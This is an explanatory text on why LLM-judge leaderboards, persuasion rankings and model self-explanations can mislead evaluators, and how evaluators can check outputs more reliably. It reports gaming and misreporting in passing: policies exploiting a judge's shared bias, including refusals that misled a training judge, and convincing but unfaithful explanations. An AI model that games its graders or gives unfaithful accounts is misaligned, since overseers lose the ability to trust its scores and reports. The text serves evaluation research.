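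Leaderboards that rank models by judges' grades can make small differences look certain if they treat every vote as a separate observation. For example, ten judges voting on 100 prompts would count as 1,000 observations. Hossain and colleagues found that, in one category, this mistake created a statistically significant lead in 28% of simulated comparisons where a test that counted each prompt once showed none. In mathematics, it did so in at most 2%.

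More careful statistics can't correct a bias that all the judges share. If a policy learns to exploit one judge and the leaderboard uses another with the same weakness, the policy's rank rises along with its training reward. This happened on Arena-Hard with the Llama model whose refusals misled its training judge. *More Convincing, Not More Correct* (2026) also reports that errors learned against judges without an answer key transferred across model families. Formatting can affect the ranking even without such an exploit. *Towards Provably Unbiased LLM Judges via Bias-Bounded Evaluation* found that one judge's sensitivity to formatting inflated the scores of high-performing models on an automatic version of Arena-Hard, while the confidence intervals still looked reasonable.

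A human vote on persuasiveness also doesn't settle which model argues better. In *Evaluating the Capabilities of LLMs for Persuasive Dialogue*, Robinson, Williams and colleagues (2026) collected 9,702 comparisons of contributions to debates between people and models. The models dominated the persuasiveness ranking but did substantially worse under a formal system for determining who had won the argument.

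### Checking an answer without knowing where it came from

Suppose a model says that 9,991 is not prime because it equals 97 × 103. Anyone can do the multiplication and then trust the answer completely. The model may have tried small divisors, noticed that 9,991 is 100² − 3², or reproduced the factors from its training data. The check works equally well in each case, so it can't show how the model found the factors.

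Kim and colleagues make the same distinction when they define an explanation as a statement of why an answer is correct, which need not be why the model gave it. Checking such an explanation is enough for someone who needs only that answer, but not for someone who wants to predict what the model will do next, because the explanation may have played no part in producing the answer.

Readers often confuse an argument for an AI's answer with an account of how the AI reached it. Palod and colleagues asked participants whether an explanation helped them understand how the AI had reached its answer. Participants rated 83.0% of the one-sided arguments for an answer as helpful, though a different model had written them afterwards, but only 56.5% of the original model's reasoning traces. When they found a trace helpful, they accepted the answer 86.7% of the time and judged it correctly 55.8% of the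 time. When they found it unhelpful, their accuracy was 66.7%, mainly because they became suspicious and most of those answers were wrong.

A better test of whether an explanation reveals a model's process is whether it helps people predict the model's behaviour. In *Do LLM Self-Explanations Help Users Predict Model Behavior?* (2026), 28 people predicted a model's answers to follow-up questions. When they saw the model's explanations, their mean confidence rose from 3.21 to 4.38 out of 5, but their accuracy rose only from 61.4% to 63.4%.

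### What readers and evaluators can do

An evaluator can strip headings, bold type and bullet points from every response before a judge sees it. Soumik recommends this, or at least telling the judge to ignore formatting. Having the judge reason first reduced one model's bias towards markdown, but only from 0.76 to 0.60. Grading each response with and without its formatting, as in Su's reformatting test, shows how much of the score depends on layout. Since formatting can help people, the evaluator can restore it after grading.

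Rewriting can also reduce a judge's preference for its own style. In *Beyond the Surface* (2025), rewriting responses in another style cut an 8-billion-parameter Llama model's bias towards its own output from 18.7% to 7.2%. Neither stripping nor rewriting removes false or needless content.

A different kind of verifier can catch some of the remaining errors, preferably one that checks something the first does not, such as a program that runs the code or a search that opens the cited sources. If only judges are available, a small set of examples with trusted labels can show whether a second judge adds anything. By the formula above, two judges whose errors correlate at 0.56 count as 1.3 independent votes, while two whose errors correlate at 0.07, the average Hossain and colleagues found between leading and small open models, count as 1.9. Trusted labels matter more than the method of combining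 votes. Kohli found that established methods recovered at most 11% of the accuracy lost to shared errors, even when given the right answers.

Different kinds of judges can make the same errors. *Decision Models vs. LLMs as Rubric Judges* (2026) compared language-model judges with models built specifically to make decisions, and found that both made many of the same mistakes. Park and colleagues found that models, like people, were much worse at detecting missing steps than contradictions. Omissions were also the most common error in the natural reasoning they examined, so an evaluator who combines a model judge with a quick human check may still miss the most likely error.

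People should still read a sample of the outputs. By reading outputs, researchers discovered the refusals that had misled several judges. *Label Over Logic?* (2026) found that people and language models made different errors when judging fallacies, so a human check is worth adding. It also found that labels showing who had written an argument swayed people more than they swayed models, so the readers should not know which system produced each output.

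Wen and colleagues warn that developers who spot-check a few outputs can be misled in the same way as their evaluators. A more reliable check would draw outputs at random, include some known to be wrong, and give readers as much time as they need. It would record how many wrong outputs readers accept, since the overall approval rate can rise even as they accept more of them. The sample also has to be fairly large to detect a change like the invented example's fall from 87% to 80%. With 200 accepted answers from each version of the model, the margin of error on the difference is about 7 points, as large as the fall itself. With 400 from each, it is about 5 points.

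Someone judging a single answer can open the sources, look for a missing step, and give no credit for length or a confident tone. Asking for the case against the answer may also help. Among Palod and colleagues' participants who thought they could solve a problem given time, those who saw arguments for and against the answer judged it correctly 64.0% of the time. The figure was 51.8% for those who saw a summary of the model's reasoning and 47.4% for those who saw only the answer. These groups were small, and even the most accurate one misjudged the answer more than a third of the time.
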